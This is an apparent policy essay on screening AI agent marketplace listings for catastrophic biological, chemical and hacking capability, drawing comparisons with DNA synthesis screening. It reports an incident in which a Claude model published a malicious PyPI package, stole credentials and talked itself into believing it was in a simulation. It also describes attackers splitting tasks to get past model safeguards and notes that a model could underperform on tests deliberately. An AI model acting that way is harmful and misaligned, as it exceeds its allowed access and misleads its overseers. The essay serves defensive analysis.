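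Critics can answer that a finished agent saves its buyer the work of choosing a model, setting it up and connecting the tools. That matters much more for someone with harmful intentions and little technical skill than for a capable attacker, who is more likely to cause damage on the scale that frontier frameworks describe. In biology, a finished agent could also help capable attackers, since a person with laboratory skills may know little about software, but nobody appears to have measured this.

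The objection shows that a model's safeguards do not carry over to every agent built on it. It is a weaker argument for testing at the marketplace, because the people of most concern can get the same model in other ways.

### Harmless listings in combination

OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers a model that completes the work through connected tools. A tool for searching scientific papers, a protein design program and a connector to a contract laboratory could each easily pass a listing review. Together they might cover several steps of that work, but the published reviews assess each listing separately.

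*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the results of one harmless skill mislead the next because all the skills feed into the same running text. Some of these results look like permission. For example, one skill might check that a design file is in the right format and report "check passed". A second skill, written by someone else, might send a design to a laboratory only after a check has passed. Neither skill's author has done anything wrong, but the agent will now order designs that nobody has assessed. *Runaway Reaction* (October 2026) also studies harmless skills that produce malicious behaviour together.

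Both papers are about the security of agent skills. They support the general claim that checking each skill separately can miss a problem, but they aren't evidence that harmless listings can combine into a catastrophic capability.

The review by Davidson and colleagues contains older evidence on how abilities combine. Extra training on carefully cleaned scientific data had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of at least 67 on maths benchmarks. When researchers also had the model answer many times and submit its most common answer, the gain was more than 2,000 on two maths benchmarks. On science benchmarks, the same addition raised the estimate only from about 5 to more than 6. Combining two techniques can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, and it would be hard to predict which without a test.

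No marketplace could test every combination of skills. The 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues examined on ClawHub form about 2.3 billion pairs. Having a language model quickly read each pair once would cost about $22 million at $0.0097 per pair, the price Holzbauer and colleagues paid per skill, and would not measure what an agent could do with the skills.

Defenders of the model-layer argument have a fairly strong reply, which is that one model receives the results from every listing a person has installed. The developer's classifiers can therefore examine the whole exchange, including the requests that link one tool to the next, while each listing's author knows only their own part. The developer doesn't need to predict dangerous combinations of listings if it can recognise a dangerous request when someone makes it.

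This works only if one developer serves the model for the whole project. The operator Acronis investigated had connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools. If those models came from several companies, each company could have seen only the requests sent to its own models. Someone could also use a closed model for the innocent parts of a project and an open-weight one for the rest. This objection has the least evidence of the three, but it describes the cases that a developer would find hardest to notice.

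### A malicious package that a model published

A case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows how a registry's malware check can limit the harm from an AI model acting without supervision. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. Claude's instructions said that it had no access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

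In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It found a document that told the company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python code, but no package of that name existed. The model wrote a malicious package and published it under that name, expecting the company's computers to install it.

The registry and the computers that installed the package were real. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code copied that company's credentials, and the model used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

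Early in the run, the model reasoned that if it were on the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, but said the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

For this test, Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models. It says those safeguards would have blocked the attack, which supports the model-layer argument. But with them off, the registry's control ended the package's spread. People had built that control with human criminals in mind. It worked on a package from an AI model because a scanner can examine code regardless of who wrote it.

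PyPI is a registry for programmers, not an agent marketplace, although ClawHub's scans serve much the same purpose. PyPI's check was also slow enough that 15 systems ran the code. Still, the case shows that marketplaces' malware checks are somewhat relevant to one of the dangers in frontier frameworks, AI that acts without human control. They would not catch a connector that helps someone design a pathogen, because it would contain no malicious code.

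### The gap in the rules and the missing route to catastrophe

Neither the six marketplaces' published criteria nor the three frontier frameworks call for a test of what a particular listing adds to a model's capabilities. A vendor could therefore connect a model to dangerous tools, and the combination could go unexamined under both sets of published rules.

Demonstrating a route to catastrophe would take more evidence. Someone would have to show that a listing, or a set of them, clearly raised an agent's success at a task that stands in for severe harm, that the model's safeguards let the task through, and that a determined person couldn't get the same help as easily elsewhere. The studies of scaffolds, open-weight models and combined skills each bear on one of these points, but none connects all three.

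No documented case of such a route appears to exist, though attackers have used AI agents. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed what *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* calls the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run mostly by AI. The attackers broke complex attacks into smaller tasks for Claude, which automated 80–90% of their operations. Safeguards failed at the model layer, since the attackers used a closed model that its developer was monitoring. The campaign did not cause mass casualties, and nothing published appears to link it to a marketplace listing.

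The lack of a documented case is more reassuring for cyberattack than for biology. Hacking tools are free and widely available, so if marketplace listings gave attackers a large advantage, security researchers would probably have seen signs of it in the many attacks they investigate. Astra also shows that much of the hacking ability now comes with the model. In biology, a model needs something outside itself to do physical work, and connectors to laboratories could supply it. Davidson and colleagues gave robotic hardware for making chemicals as an example of a narrow but potentially dangerous addition. There is also the least evidence about laboratory connectors, because nobody can safely run the most direct test and attempts at biological attack are rare.

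## What a marketplace check for catastrophic capability could look like

A marketplace couldn't give every listing the tests that OpenAI gave Astra, but it could start with smaller checks. It could require vendors to name the model an agent runs on, ask publishers to declare sensitive functions, send a few listings to a model developer for a joint test, verify users of the riskiest tools, and collect incident reports once a listing is live.

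A check for catastrophic capability could be modeled on OpenAI's existing rule for plugins that embed web pages. Plugin authors must explain what each page does, why the plugin embeds it and who controls its domain. The review may then take longer, and hosting the pages on the author's own domain doesn't guarantee approval. The rule probably exists because a page can show users things that no reviewer saw, and it doesn't treat embedded pages as malicious.

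A reviewer checking a connector that sends orders to a contract laboratory can likewise read the order form but not the future orders. A marketplace could keep OpenAI's procedure and add a few biological, chemical and hacking functions to the features that trigger it.

### Naming the model

Google Cloud's form for agents has an optional field for the underlying model. Filling it in would take a vendor about a minute, and making it compulsory would cost the operator almost nothing. The operator could then identify finished agents built on open-weight models, where no model developer monitors the requests, and ask their vendors what safeguards they have added.

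A vendor could easily misreport which model its agent uses, or change the model the day after the review. Many agents have no single model to report because customers choose it, and skills and MCP servers run on whatever model the installer uses. A marketplace operator can confirm which model an agent uses only if it serves the model itself, as Google does for agents in Gemini Enterprise. Otherwise, it would have to rely on a contract that makes a false report grounds for removal.

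The model field is useful mainly because any test of what a listing adds has to start from a particular model. Knowing which model an agent uses isn't enough to tell whether the agent is dangerous.

### Declaring dual-use functions

A declaration on the submission form could ask whether any tool can design, order or make biological or chemical material, control laboratory or industrial equipment, or find or exploit flaws in other people's computer systems. A publisher who answered yes would explain the function, as OpenAI asks authors to do for embedded pages, and a reviewer would read the explanation.

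The form would take most publishers a few minutes. The reviewers' workload would depend on how the questions are worded, especially any about hacking. Jiang and colleagues counted almost 50 times as many skills for cyberattack as for weapons development, so a broad question about hacking would probably give reviewers far more listings to check than one about biology.

Declarations are meant for listings that add capabilities, whose publishers usually run honest businesses. Dishonest publishers, such as someone selling a phishing kit, will not declare anything. The contract laboratory, however, wants researchers to find its connector, so it has good reason to describe what the connector does. Sellers who fear a slower review and hobbyists who never thought of their tool as dual-use are more likely to stay silent.

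Software could catch some undeclared functions by comparing a listing's declaration with its text. OpenAI has moved in this direction with its labels for read-only and destructive tools. Tool authors no longer have to justify these labels unless the automated review flags them. A marketplace could also remove a listing for an undeclared function without having to prove bad intent.

However, filled-in fields can be falsely reassuring. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, points out that a review-status field on a registry page does not prove that a person inspected the skill.

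### How DNA companies screen orders and customers

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because nearly all their customers are legitimate and a few possible orders could help someone build a pathogen. The risk became public in 2006, when somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that hadn't vetted them adequately, as *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes the practice on which recent standards agree. Put together with sequence screening, it works roughly like this:

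1. The company verifies the identity of every customer.
2. Software compares the order with known "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, the company checks whether the customer is a legitimate user of such material and whether the stated use makes sense.
4. The company fills the order or refuses it. If the order looks suspicious, it may also report the customer to the authorities, who are responsible for investigating.

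Screening was largely voluntary for years, although *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that companies in more than 50 countries have long had to screen to comply with export controls. In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised framework within 90 days.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, using software verified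 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that research without federal money makes up 25% of work on human pathogens in the US. Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one law that covers all suppliers. Until a law passes, a future administration could revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

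Screening also has technical weaknesses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, because the policy applies only to new ones. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* adds that a buyer can look for the supplier with the laxest standards. Customer checks can also fail because a malicious buyer may work inside a legitimate institution, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes.

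AI has created another weakness in screening. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some protein sequences redesigned with AI got past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software's makers released fixes before the study came out.

### Where the comparison breaks down

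A sequence from the smallpox genome is concerning no matter who orders it or when, so software can screen DNA orders for it. No comparable reference list exists for tools, because how much a tool adds to catastrophic capability depends on the model that uses it.

A DNA company also sees every order, while a marketplace reviews a connector once and may never see what users ask of it. And unlike the company's physical product, a skill is only text, so anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

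The laboratory in the example is like a DNA supplier, because it receives each design and decides whether to make it. A marketplace could therefore leave the screening to the laboratory and check only that it happens. For DNA, it could accept ordering connectors only from suppliers certified under the new US policy. That rule would take little work and require no knowledge of the model, but it would not cover chemicals, or laboratories that test proteins without selling DNA.

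The comparison works better for listings that matter only in combination. In *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*, Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) argue that software should assess short fragments together, within an order or across orders, by measuring how much of a gene or genome they would jointly cover. The company that runs an agent's host application could likewise review a user's installed connectors as a set.

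### Testing a listing with the model developer

A joint test would compare how often a model succeeds at a stand-in for a dangerous task when it has the listing and when it doesn't. Of the five checks, only this one could measure a listing's effect and so catch one that adds capability.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time alone and 40% of the time with a connector. Testers would need about 80 runs with the connector and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. AISI estimated a cost of roughly $85 a run for closed models, so the 160 runs would cost about $13,600, not counting staff time and task design.

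OpenAI and Anthropic could run such tests in-house for their own directories. AWS or ClawHub would have to persuade a model developer to test the listing, and that developer might compete with the marketplace or the vendor. The publisher would also have to give outsiders access to a working version.

Tests of biological capabilities need harmless stand-in tasks, and a 2026 experiment suggests that these can be realistic. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. The cost of making a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, counting only the reaction components, and people still had to keep the laboratory running. A developer could use a similar task to measure how much a laboratory connector contributes, although the experiment wasn't designed as a safety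 test.

A result would apply only to the versions of the model and listing tested. Testers would have to repeat the test for each important new model and each change to the listing's tools, and a model could still mislead them by deliberately underperforming. Testing would therefore make sense for a few dozen listings at most, and the marketplace would need a less demanding way to choose them.

### How many flags would be right

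In this hypothetical example, a marketplace has 100,000 listings, and 20 of them would add a seriously dangerous capability. An automatic screen flags 90% of those 20 (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the rest (its specificity).

The screen flags 18 of the 20. It also flags 1% of the other 99,980 listings, or about 1,000, so under 2% of its flags are right. The screen is quite accurate, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless listings outnumber dangerous ones by about 5,000 to one.

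Suppose a person then reviews every flagged listing, with the same sensitivity and specificity as the software, and makes mistakes independently of it. About 16 of the 18 dangerous listings remain, along with 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct. If each review takes four hours, all of them take about 4,070 hours, or more than two people's full-time work for a year. Joint tests of the remaining 26 listings would cost about $350,000 at $13,600 each.

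The benefit of using two screens depends on whether their errors are independent. If both screens use the same description, alarming vocabulary may cause both to flag a harmless virology tool.

| Mistakes of the second screen | Right flags left | Wrong flags left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Repeats a tenth of the first screen's false alarms | 16 | 109 | 13% |
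| The same as the first screen's | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |

In the last case, the marketplace spends 4,070 hours and learns nothing, and testing everything that remains would cost almost $14 million. Even a 10% overlap in false alarms removes most of the second screen's benefit. The second screen should therefore use different evidence from the first. If the first uses software to read the text, the second could have a person run the tools or question the publisher.

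Requiring both screens to agree also lets through more of the dangerous listings. The first screen misses two of the 20, and the independent reviewer wrongly clears about two more.

Some security scanners fall far short of the invented 99% specificity. *SkillSentry* (2026) found that scanners using language models or agents wrongly flagged between 43% and 54% of harmless skills on one benchmark. At a 43% false-positive rate, the first screen would produce about 43,000 flags, which would take over 170,000 hours to review. SkillSentry's own method, which checks what a skill does when it runs, rarely rejected a harmless skill.

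A tool called MalSkills did much better on a real collection. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that it flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and manual review confirmed 400 of those as malicious. The 220 false alarms were about 0.15% of the skills scanned. At that rate, the first screen in the invented example would flag about 150 harmless listings, and the reviews would take about 670 hours. But the researchers didn't know how many malicious skills the tool had missed, and malicious code is probably easier to recognise than a legitimate tool that happens to make a strong model dangerous.

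### Verifying users and reporting incidents

Verifying users would address harm that depends on who is using a tool. A marketplace could copy the tiers that DNA companies use, asking little of most users but requiring proof of affiliation and purpose for a few sensitive connectors. OpenAI already restricts one security plugin to approved teams. Model developers could help, because their programmes for trusted researchers have already done much of the checking.

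Verification mainly burdens legitimate users, some of whom have no institution to vouch for them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* considers a stricter system for DNA synthesis, in which only customers with a government licence could buy, and concludes that it would severely restrict the market. Verification also works only while the publisher controls access. The publisher can block unapproved users from a remote server but can't stop them from using a copy of a downloaded skill. An approved user could still misuse the tool or lose control of their account.

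Incident reports would cover what the earlier checks missed. ClawHub already accepts reports about misleading or unsafe skills. This check would add reports about how people used a listing, for instance from a laboratory that received an alarming order through its connector. The marketplace could suspend the listing and pass the report to the model's developer, who can look at the account's other activity.

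Reports are easy to collect, but they're useful only if marketplaces share them. According to OWASP, the same attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh and exploited the two registries' failure to share scanning results. Companies may be reluctant to exchange information about customers. For DNA suppliers, *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who share it.

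Reporting is a limited safeguard against catastrophic harm because a report of a successful attack comes too late. The system therefore depends on reports of near misses, but a tool that works as advertised for a careful attacker may not produce any.

### Unlisted tools and published lists

None of these checks reaches a custom connector that a user adds by typing in its address. The company that runs the host application could close part of this gap. Claude receives the descriptions of a custom connector's tools when someone connects it, so Anthropic could scan them then, much as Microsoft validates agents that never reach a store. Anthropic could also ask the user for verification before completing the connection. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer would avoid all of these checks.

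Strict marketplaces could also lose publishers to lax ones. NTI describes the same problem in DNA synthesis, where responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. A directory could more easily defend a check that delays a listing by two weeks if the other directories had it too.

A public label such as "sensitive biology tool" might also help people who want to misuse these tools find them in a large directory. To reduce this kind of risk, DNA policy specialists Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) include "strategic ambiguity" among their goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

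A marketplace could follow this by publishing its questions and keeping the flags on individual listings private. But publishers then wouldn't know why their review had slowed down, and outsiders couldn't check whether the operator was applying its own rules. A public list also seems less dangerous for tools than for DNA suppliers, because honest publishers already describe what their tools do and anyone can search for "protein design". A list of tools that had failed a joint test would be far more useful to an attacker, and there is a good case for never publishing one.

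### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Researchers and standards groups have proposed several extensions to listing review, but these focus on security for the person who installs a skill. None appears to call for testing whether a listing adds a catastrophic capability.

OWASP's Universal Skill Format, proposed in June 2026, comes closest to a declaration. Authors would state which files a skill reads and writes, which internet domains it contacts, and whether it can run system commands. The format also has fields for a scan result, a signature, and a risk tier from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive). It has no field for biology, chemistry or offensive hacking, although a registry could add one. OWASP warns that a platform that doesn't support the tiers would silently drop them when someone moves a skill there.

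Other proposals concern the procedure for checking skills. *SkillScreen* (2026) has a model score a skill's instructions and sends those with high scores to a person, as in the invented example. It looks for attacks on users that appear in the text or are carried out by a prescribed setup step, and leaves attacks that exist only in code to other tools. *SkillProbe* (2026) would audit skills before a registry accepts them, checking whether each skill does what it claims and whether several skills could be chained together in an attack.

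*Scan Before You Install* (2026) proposes a common marketplace, run by a neutral party, that would apply the same criteria to every published version from the participating sources. This would reduce the incentive to move to a laxer registry. The criteria would cover vulnerabilities. The paper also recommends analysing the set of skills a user has installed and controlling how they interact while the agent runs, because screening skills individually can't establish that a combination is safe.

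NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a public request for information on AI agents in January 2026. OWASP cites the request as official recognition that businesses have not worked out how to govern agent security.
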